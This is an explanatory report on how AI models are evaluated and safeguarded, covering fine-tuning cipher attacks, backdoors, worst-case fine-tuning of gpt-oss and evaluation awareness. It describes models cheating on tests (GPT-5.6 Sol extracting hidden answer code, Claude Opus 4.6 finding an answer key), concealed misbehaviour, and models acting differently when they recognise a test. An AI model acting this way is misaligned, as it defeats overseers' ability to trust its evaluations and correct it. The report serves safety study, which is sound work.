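*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, published in August 2025, tested a defence that works each time somebody uses the model, unlike an audit, which happens once before deployment. The paper focuses on attacks in which the tuned model learns to exchange harmful messages in a code, so that an outside filter sees only harmless or meaningless text.

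The defence is a probe, a very small classifier that uses the model's internal values instead of its words. It takes the values at one layer after the model has processed the last piece of a request, and estimates the probability that the request is harmful. The idea is that a model must in some sense understand a coded request to answer it, and that this understanding may produce a recognisable pattern in the internal values even when the text shows no sign of harm.

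The researchers trained probes on several tuned models and tested them on others, including seven malicious ones and six harmless ones. The probes detected over 99% of the attacks, even when these used kinds of code the probes hadn't been trained on, and added very little computation. They did better than a separate model that read the incoming requests, and better than the tuned model when it was asked to judge the requests itself. The tuned model's judgments are less trustworthy because the attacker helped train it.

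Only someone with access to the model's internals can run a probe, so this is a benefit of hosting the tuned model. The probes' 99% shouldn't be compared with the auditing agent's 56%, because the probes faced one family of attacks and judged individual requests, while the agent faced several families and judged whole jobs. The researchers found that harmfulness doesn't correspond to a single pattern inside the model, so any one probe may miss some of it. They recommend using their benchmark alongside other safety tests. They describe the false-alarm rates as low to moderate, but a moderate rate could be a serious problem for a service that handles millions of requests.

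### What a 1% false-alarm rate means at scale

False alarms matter so much because malicious jobs are presumably rare. Nobody outside the providers knows how rare, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose customers submit 100,000 fine-tuning jobs, 10 of them malicious, and a detector performs as the single auditing agent did with all its tools.

- Of the 99,990 innocent jobs, a 1% false-alarm rate flags about 1,000.
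- Of the 10 malicious jobs, a detection rate of 56.2% flags between 5 and 6.
- The provider therefore has about 1,005 flagged jobs, and roughly one in 180 is malicious. Four or five malicious jobs pass unflagged.

OpenAI said in *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) that its customers had trained hundreds of thousands of models.

If the provider blocked every flagged job automatically, it would turn away about 1,000 honest customers to stop five or six attackers. Flags are more useful for deciding which jobs a person should review. At an hour per case, reviewing them all would take about 1,000 hours, or half a year's work for one person, which a large company can staff. Reviewing them well is harder, because the reviewer would see about 180 cases for every real attack, many of them odd but innocent, and the real one may use data that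 looks harmless to a person too. The agent's written evidence should help, since a reviewer can give the tuned model the suspected trigger and check whether it complies.

Catching more attacks would not reduce the number of cases to review. A detector that caught all 10 attacks at the same false-alarm rate would still flag 1,010 cases, 99% of them innocent. Cutting the innocent cases to 100 would require a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and a trial with 100 harmless audits is too small to show whether a detector has reached that. Even the ten-agent version, which raised no false alarms in 100 audits, could still have a true rate of around 3%.

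If an attacker submits three malicious jobs, each with an independent 56.2% chance of detection, there is an 82% chance that at least one gets through and a 92% chance that the provider flags at least one. Much therefore depends on what the provider does after the first confirmed attack. If it can connect the three jobs to the same person, it can withdraw the ones it missed, though separate accounts make this harder, as they do when it monitors prompts. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, because an attacker who finds a method that the agent handles badly can keep using it.

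Hosted fine-tuning therefore seems reasonably safe when a tuned model could do only limited harm and the provider tests every tuned model and keeps monitoring it. For a model whose unrestricted abilities could help cause mass casualties, a detector that misses nearly half of known attacks is not enough, and it makes more sense to offer tuning only to vetted customers or not at all.

### OpenAI's withdrawal and the services that remain

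OpenAI is ending the fine-tuning service on which most of this research was done. On 7 May 2026, it notified developers that organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job could no longer start one. From 2 July 2026, it also excluded organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

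OpenAI says it is ending self-serve fine-tuning because it sees "fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". In an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), the company explained that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, and that prompting has become cheaper and faster. The quoted explanation doesn't mention safety, and the decision makes sense without a hidden safety motive, since a little-used service is expensive to maintain.

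Customers can keep using a tuned model until OpenAI retires its base model. GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini were due to shut down on 23 October 2026, along with their tuned versions. OpenAI has since set 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, so a customer who tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will normally have about a week to use the result. Some customers may be able to keep access for longer by arranging dedicated capacity.

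Customers can still fine-tune some OpenAI models through Microsoft. In February 2026, *Fine-tune gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini only on Microsoft Foundry* (davevoutila, 2026) announced that Microsoft would extend training on those two models for its current customers. In May, Microsoft listed GPT-5 as generally available, but gated, for reinforcement fine-tuning, the method that uses a grader. GPT-5 is more capable than any model on OpenAI's own list of tunable models, and gating lets Microsoft choose who may tune it. A developer could gate hosted tuning in the same way, as one stage of a gradual release.

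Google and Amazon had not followed OpenAI by May 2026. Sawers reports that business customers could still tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's Bedrock. The Claude tuning service that Anthropic announced in September 2024 covered Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from an earlier generation.

Customers who lose access to OpenAI's service can also move to open-weight models, since the methods for tuning those still work. This is harmless for most customers, but none of the provider's checks apply to a model that someone tunes on their own machines.

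## What does passing a pre-deployment evaluation show?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it has to rely almost entirely on the tests it ran before release as grounds for trusting the model. How much a pass shows depends on what the evaluators looked for, how much of the model they could examine, and whether the model behaved during the test as it would for ordinary users.

### From a feared harm to a verdict

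An evaluation for dangerous capabilities starts with a threat model, an account of who or what might cause a particular harm and by what steps. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it considered whether the model might automate AI research and whether it might copy itself and keep running outside anyone's control. METR judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement with respect to both threats. That judgment doesn't cover other threats, such as biological weapons.

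The evaluators then turn the threat into tasks. If they fear that an untrained person could use the model to break into a company's network, they might divide the attack into finding a weakness, exploiting it and avoiding notice, and then set the model several tasks for each stage. A list of known risks can help them avoid obvious gaps. Microsoft and NVIDIA published one in October 2026 with five categories and 30 more specific risk types, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. But a general-purpose model has many uses that nobody has thought of, and a list can't include them.

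The next step is elicitation, in which the evaluators try different prompts, give the model tools, and let it make several attempts at each task. They may also build scaffolding, which is software that runs the model's commands and returns the results to it so that it can work through a long task. The same weights can do much better with good scaffolding than without it.

The evaluators run the tasks with the safeguards off and on. If the model can't complete the network tasks even with its safeguards off, weak safeguards matter much less. If it completes them with the safeguards off but refuses with them on, the case for release depends on the safeguards, so somebody has to try to break those too. For an open-weight model, the result without safeguards matters most.

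In 2026, AI agents reached real computer systems outside their test environments, and CBS News reports that OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers. Evaluators therefore have to contain a model while testing it, especially when its safeguards are off.

Finally, the evaluators compare the results with a threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. A test only scores the model on a set of software tasks, so someone has to judge whether the score means the model has reached the threshold. A pass depends on that judgement as well as the score, and even an accurate score is of little use if the threshold is in the wrong place.

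### What the evaluators can examine

Outside evaluators can find only what their access lets them look for. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues published a taxonomy with three levels of access, based on the depth of evaluators' access to the model, the information they get and the time they have. Charnock and colleagues think these levels match the standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

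| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: prompts and outputs | Minimal | Minor updates, or models that pose little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internals, and fine-tuning on the evaluators' data | Substantial | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: full access to internals, and fine-tuning with the evaluators' own training objective | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

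Even with black-box access, evaluators may be able to switch off the filters and read the chain of thought (the steps a reasoning model writes before it answers), which helps them tell whether the model refused a task or couldn't do it. However, they can learn about the model only by sampling its outputs, and the results depend on how well they prompt it. Charnock and colleagues describe black-box methods as unreliable for finding backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards).

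Grey-box access can make the measurements more precise. An evaluator who sees the next-word probabilities can calculate how likely a particular harmful answer is, even if it is too rare to appear in a few thousand samples. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that prompting misses. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists further techniques by the access they require. For instance, evaluators can measure how strongly small changes in the input affect the output, and unusual patterns may reveal a planted trigger. With access to the internals, they can also change the values that represent a concept and see how the model's behaviour changes.

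White-box access gives evaluators the widest choice of methods, but they need time to use it. Under the code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one to three weeks, evaluators can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. But a longer period gives the developer more time to change the model before release.

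Charnock and colleagues also warn that one kind of access doesn't replace another. For example, evaluators who had all the training data but couldn't inspect the model's internals would still find some backdoors very hard to detect.

For METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026), OpenAI provided the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, along with the raw chain of thought, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire. METR used the models through an API, so in Charnock and colleagues' terms this was black-box access with some extra information. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns against relying on the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information.

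### Three thousand trials without a failure

Suppose evaluators send a model 3,000 harmful requests and it refuses every one. If the trials are independent and the model complies with any one request with probability p, the chance of 3,000 refusals in a row is (1 − p)^3000. If p were 0.1%, that chance would be just under 5%, so the evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would therefore take around three million trials without a failure.

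The true rate may be zero, since the limit isn't an estimate of it. But suppose the rate is 0.1% and an attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in 3,000 independent attempts is then 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%. It reaches 50% after about 693 attempts.

Both 95% figures come from the same equation, which shows why testing is harder than attacking. If evaluators make only as many attempts as the attacker, they can rule out only failure rates at which the attacker would almost certainly succeed. For an attacker making 3,000 attempts to have at most a 5% chance of success, the failure rate must be below about 0.0017%. To show that, the evaluators would need about 175,000 trials without a failure, 58 times as many as the attacker makes.

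A provider that notices the repeated attempts can ban the user, but nobody can count the attempts on a downloaded copy.

The calculation also assumes that each trial provides new information. If the 3,000 requests were 30 basic requests, each worded in 100 ways, the model might respond the same way to every version of a request. In the worst case, the evaluation would amount to only 30 trials, and the upper limit would be about 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

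An even bigger problem is that the limit applies only to inputs like those in the test. Suppose a model always fails on one unusual phrasing, which appears in one of every 100,000 requests in the pool the evaluators draw from. A random sample of 3,000 requests has a 97% chance of missing it. The evaluators' claim of a failure rate below 0.1% would be correct, but an attacker who discovered the phrasing would succeed every time. Evaluators can reduce this problem by searching for weaknesses as an attacker would, instead of sampling at random. But then the requests are no longer a random sample, so if the search finds nothing, the evaluators can't calculate a failure rate from that result in the same way.

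### Why a capability result is a minimum

An evaluation can show that a model is able to complete a task, but a failure shows only that the model didn't complete it with the prompts, tools and time it was given. A capability result is therefore normally a lower bound on what the model can do. Someone else may get better results from the same weights by fine-tuning them or using better scaffolding. This is a particular worry with open-weight models, because evaluators may have only a week with the model, while users can keep improving their methods for years.

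METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how hard it can be to establish even a minimum. METR reports a 50% time horizon, which eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains as the estimated time a human would need for tasks the model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model can keep running. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR's estimate was 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

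GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffolding. The evaluation's result depended on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

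| How METR scored cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success may overstate the ability, because the tasks weren't meant to measure skill at finding an answer key, though that skill is a concern for computer security. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and it says the wording of the prompts and task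 instructions may affect how often a model cheats.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but part of the evidence came from the model's developer, and METR's own test could not have settled the question.

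### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

The problems so far can arise without anyone intending them, but someone may also have designed a model to pass. They could plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. If the trigger is a sequence of eight words, each from a list of 2,000, there are 2,000^8, or about 2.6 × 10^26, possible sequences. Evaluators who could try a billion a second would need about eight billion years to try them all.

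Ordinary testing is almost useless against such a trigger. The model might fail on practically no normal requests, so it would pass 3,000 trials, or three million, and still misbehave every time someone used the trigger. Evaluators don't always have to guess the whole sequence, because part of it may be enough to set off the behavior, or the trigger may leave traces in the model's internals. Whether they can rely on finding such traces is partly a mathematical question.

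*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some cases testers can't detect a backdoor hidden in a model. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that approves or refuses loan applications. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it make tiny changes to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the classifier approves it. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on sample applications and find nothing wrong.

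One of their proofs applies to any classifier and covers evaluators who can only query the model. It uses digital signatures, which are cryptographic codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If nobody can forge the signatures, no method that runs in a practical amount of time can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Trying every input, for example, would take impossibly long.

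Another proof covers evaluators who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. If the company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses, no efficient procedure can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. This result is much narrower, because it covers only two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random units. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. For random Fourier features, these are problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). For the one-layer networks, it is the planted clique problem, which is to find a hidden cluster in a network of linked points. Most cryptographers would accept such assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

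These proofs show that, if their assumptions hold, no general method can guarantee to find all backdoors, but not that every backdoor in a large language model is undetectable from the inside. Goldwasser and colleagues also considered ways to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. Further training may not work, because their signature-based backdoors can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can help, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. The customer could also demand proof that the trainer followed the training method correctly and used properly generated random numbers, but this adds a lot of work and doesn't help a customer who relies on the trainer to design the method.

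Attackers who can only tamper with the labels on training examples have less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors installed only in this way, a category that Kaneko says includes most backdoors in the literature on language models. The attacker has to use training to teach the model which inputs are triggers, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails.

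Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. With the easier rule, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. With the harder one, neither did better than chance. He found no setting in which a backdoor worked for the attacker but the defender could not recover it.

This result helps a defender who already has examples of the trigger, perhaps from investigating an incident. It is less helpful before release, when evaluators may have no examples and may not even know that a backdoor exists. Kaneko says that full access to the weights doesn't by itself provide representative examples. His result also doesn't cover backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights.

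### Checking that it is the same model

Because testing is so weak against planted behaviour, users also need to know where a model came from. Scovetta (2026), in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, announced joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA for companies that run open-weight models themselves. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise these companies to "establish provenance before behavior", which means confirming that their file is the one the developer published before considering how the model behaves.

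Cryptographic signing lets anyone who downloads a model check whether the file has changed since the developer signed it. If even a single weight has changed, the check fails. NVIDIA signs the models on its own distribution platform so that customers can verify their origin and integrity. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk.

Recent experiments suggest they are right to worry. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to put a backdoor into a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. When the altered model worked as a coding agent and encountered its trigger, it handed over a project's credentials. Separately, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's weights.

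If the check fails, users also learn that the published test results may not apply to their copy. But a valid signature proves only that the file hasn't changed since the developer signed it. It offers no protection if the developer planted the backdoor or someone else tampered with the training before the signing, which are the situations Goldwasser and colleagues had in mind. Users who can't inspect the training therefore still have to trust the people who did it.

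### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently under test even if no one planted that behavior, because many models can now tell a test from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A model can pick up on an artificial scenario or a familiar question format much as it picks up on any other pattern in text, so this ability doesn't require consciousness. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a benchmark of difficult web searches. It guessed from the style of the questions which benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it.

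*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project that included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the best recent measurements of how well models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. They had 12 models read the transcripts and answer up to five questions about each, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to assess the model. Each model's score was how often it rated a random test as more likely to be a test than a random real conversation. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where chance is 0.5. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones, so later models may well do better still.

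Li and colleagues regard this as an upper limit on what models detect unprompted, because they asked the models directly. However, a model could hide its ability by answering dishonestly, and nobody has tested for this. The real conversations came from public collections that may not resemble any provider's traffic. The scores also depend on which model wrote the real conversations. All the judges rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like, and Li and colleagues had to develop a correction for such differences.

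Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Work by Apollo Research and OpenAI in 2025 provides the strongest evidence that it can. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's head, Hobbhahn (2025), puts evaluation awareness at 20.6% in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The models took more covert harmful actions when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and fewer when researchers inserted such reasoning. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that training against scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' wishes, reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation. The models may therefore have behaved better partly because they recognised the test.

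In a March 2026 follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This awareness doesn't always make a model look safer. OpenAI's account of the research explains that a model may correctly recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the evaluators want it to follow every instruction, including dangerous ones. The researchers also found some chains of thought so elaborate that they couldn't tell whether the model believed it was in a test.

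Other results are less worrying. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same when they say they are being tested. It also cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. These results are compatible with the experiments by Apollo and OpenAI, because a model may mention a test without changing its behaviour, or change its behaviour without mentioning the test. There are signs that the second happens. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic examined its models' internal activations and found patterns consistent with recognising a test in about 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark, 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, and under 1% of real conversations. Reading the chain of thought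 would therefore miss some cases in which a model recognises a test.

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour under test minus its rate in ordinary use. In an invented example, a developer will release a model only if it schemes in at most 10% of cases in ordinary use. The model schemes in 5% of test cases, so it appears to pass. But if recognising the test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25%, and the model should have failed. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the differential for most behaviours. Running more of the same tests doesn't help, because they all have the same bias.

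Evaluators can make tests look more like real use, or compare a model's behaviour in obvious tests with its behaviour in realistic ones. If they have access to the model's internals, they can also adjust its activations during a test. Hua and colleagues, also cited in the disposition-drift paper, trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then used such adjustments to make it behave during tests as it did with real users. An evaluator without that access may have to abandon the assessment. One outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

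### What evaluators do find

Testing is still useful, because evaluators can trust a bad result much more than a good one. A good result may mean only that the model hid an ability, whereas a model can't demonstrate an ability it lacks without cheating. If a model designs a working attack or a safeguard fails, the evaluators have found a real danger, whether or not the model recognised the test. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models might meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons.

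Behaviour tests can be informative in the same way. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol cheating, and OpenAI shared incidents in which the model had concealed misbehaviour. This somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. METR thinks a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell such a model from one that had really improved.

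Evaluators can also repeat a test after the developer changes something. Suppose a safeguard fails on 30 of 1,000 attack prompts, the developer strengthens it, and it then fails on 3 of the same 1,000. The comparison shows that the change helped with those prompts, but neither number is a good estimate of the risk, because the prompts may not represent what real attackers would try. The evaluators should also add new prompts, in case the developer fixed the safeguard only for the examples it had seen.

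Tools for repeated testing are becoming easier to get. In December 2026, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tests and training methods developed with Microsoft and other partners. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that developers can use it to find a model's weaknesses and measure how well a fix works. The risk list behind it is also part of a public index that tests models on both harmful and legitimate requests, so a model that refuses everything can't get a good result.

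A developer can repeat its tests after each of its own changes to a model, but not after every change other people make to published weights.

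## Can a developer test what an attacker could turn the model into?

Before releasing an open-weight model, a developer can modify it as an attacker would, making the most dangerous version it can, and test that version. This is usually called worst-case testing. If even that version can't do serious harm, the developer has some reason to think that other people's versions won't either, though it can't test them all.

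Testing only the released version can badly understate what an attacker could make the model do. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer. A copy that OpenAI had trained to comply and to be better at biology scored above the approximate level of human experts.

Developers have often relied on refusals anyway. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the OpenAI study that produced this example, notes that recent open-weight releases came with estimates of harm based on how often the model refused unsafe prompts. Meta reported no tampering tests before releasing Llama 2 and Llama 3, according to *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025).

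### The attacker OpenAI imagined

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, Wallace and colleagues carried out malicious fine-tuning on a near-final copy of the larger model. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could do a lot of further training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. In the four-part scheme that Concordia AI and Z.AI use, such an attacker falls between a professional team and a well-resourced actor.

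The researchers also used OpenAI's own best methods for reinforcement learning, which few real attackers would have. The assumption about money was less generous. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA H100 chips. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $4 million, also a seven-figure sum. So a lack of expertise and data, along with the cost of failed attempts, probably does more to stop the imagined attacker from training such a model than the computing bill for the final run.

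The researchers trained the model further to remove its refusals. This brought the refusal rate on unsafe prompts down to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities, as measured by benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. They also tried to raise its abilities in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on expert material and on using a web browser, and for cybersecurity they had it practise on hacking exercises. Someone could do similar training for good reasons, so a dangerous version might also appear as a by-product of ordinary scientific or security work.

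OpenAI's framework tracks a third danger, AI self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues left it out of the fine-tuning because they thought that the model was far from the threshold and that a little more training wouldn't change this.

A worst-case test produces the kind of model the developer worries an attacker could make, so OpenAI kept the modified weights private and published only a general account of the training.

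### How the modified model did in biology

The researchers compared the modified model with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" threshold in its Preparedness Framework, so o3 represented a level of capability that was still acceptable. In biology, a model reaches High, which is below "Critical", if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker could get from it with jailbreaks or by splitting up harmful requests.

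They also compared it with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. These comparisons were meant to show whether gpt-oss would add anything to what people could already download. The table gives the results on OpenAI's four main biology tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | Expert score | Modified gpt-oss against experts | Against open-weight rivals |
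|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | About level with all three |
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions that call for hands-on experience | 80% | Below | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek |
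| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below | Clearly above all three |

The modified model scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and lower on the other three tests. The one-point lead may be noise, since o3 is also ahead on Tacit Knowledge in the model card, which used the release version of gpt-oss.

The model was good at questions that someone could answer from reading, but weaker at working out why an experiment had failed, even though the researchers had added training data aimed at this weakness. Whether a score counts as below expert level depends on how one defines the expert. For Tacit Knowledge, the 80% is the score of the experts' most common answers. The expert at the 80th percentile scored only 63%, and OpenAI reports that all the models it tested beat that. For TroubleshootingBench, however, the table gives the score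 of the expert at the 80th percentile.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the modified gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. SecureBio also tried other tasks, including manual attempts to get dangerous help from the model, and judged the modified model less reliable and less thorough than o3 overall.

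Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's analysis, so OpenAI tested them itself. It concluded that they were competitive with the modified gpt-oss, and that releasing gpt-oss therefore wouldn't significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. Wallace and colleagues are a little more cautious and accept that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability.

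### Why cyber training changed so little

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system or program to find hidden text. They kept a set of professional-level challenges for the final test. The model had a terminal with security tools and could browse the web, except for sites that contained the solutions.

The modified model scored slightly higher than the original on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. It scored 3 percentage points below o3. The researchers also tested the models on five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to plan and carry out an entire attack. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of them without help.

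Removing refusals accounted for much of the gain in biology, but the original gpt-oss never refused the cyber tests, so removing refusals couldn't raise its scores there. Browsing didn't help much either. The modified model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases and found something useful by browsing in only 4%. Most of its failures had little to do with security knowledge. It managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively on these general skills.

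Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to improve the results, including training on a stronger model's successful solutions and letting the model choose between several possible next steps, but none added more than four percentage points. The standard score already counted a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. They estimated that an attacker who kept trying would need about 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. This might be practical for someone searching open-source code for weaknesses on their own machines, but it would be much riskier on a live system, where hundreds of failed attempts are likely to attract attention.

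### Half the biology data, about the same ability

When OpenAI pre-trained gpt-oss, it filtered out hazardous material and also cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size. It didn't make the same cut for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general abilities, so the researchers expected o4-mini to be better at biology. But after they removed the refusals from both models, the two did about equally well.

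This result suggests that training a model on somewhat less biology may do little to make it safer. It is also reassuring in one way, because if halving the data reduced the model's abilities so little, an attacker might not gain much by restoring the other half. However, the comparison was between two different models, so it can't isolate the effect of the data. Halving the data may also work very differently from removing nearly all the dangerous material, which is the aim of data filtering. Wallace and colleagues say that restoring the filtered documents might raise the model's abilities further.

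### From the results to the release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either biology or cybersecurity, even after the malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI then published the weights.

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang had reviewed the method beforehand as outsiders, and OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. METR (2025) made 17 of the 22 and considered six of its own highly urgent. It judged that OpenAI had carried out five of those six, for example by adding training data closer to ProtocolQA, a biology test. METR had pressed for this data because an earlier model, o3, had already passed the expert scores on the other three biology tests, so a lot depended on ProtocolQA.

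OpenAI only partly met the sixth request, which was for clear criteria for calling a model High. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but didn't share them or the reasoning behind them, so outsiders can see the scores but can't check whether they justify the verdict. This matters because, for example, either 63% or 80% could be used as the expert score for Tacit Knowledge.

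METR's task was also narrow. It reviewed the method for malicious fine-tuning and did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. It could only make suggestions that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and OpenAI had to approve its report before publication. OpenAI also did not ask it to consider attackers with more resources than the one in the study. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model and then publishes the weights for others to use. The start-up needn't intend any harm, and its model could be considerably more capable in biology than anything OpenAI tested.

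There are other reasons to be careful about concluding from these results that a release is safe. The researchers didn't fine-tune the rival open models in the same way, because they lacked the capacity to do it for all of them. This probably strengthens one of OpenAI's conclusions. If an unmodified Kimi K2 is already about level with a modified gpt-oss, a modified Kimi K2 would presumably be at least as good, and gpt-oss adds even less than the scores suggest. But it also means that nobody measured the worst case for the open models already in circulation, so finding that gpt-oss adds little to them doesn't establish that they are safe.

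The comparison with o3 was informative because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High in a fairly close call. By the time OpenAI published the study, it was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. "Below o3" was a reasonable test for one model in August 2025, but it isn't a general standard. A developer who uses it for a later model also has to accept OpenAI's unpublished reasons for where it set the threshold for High.

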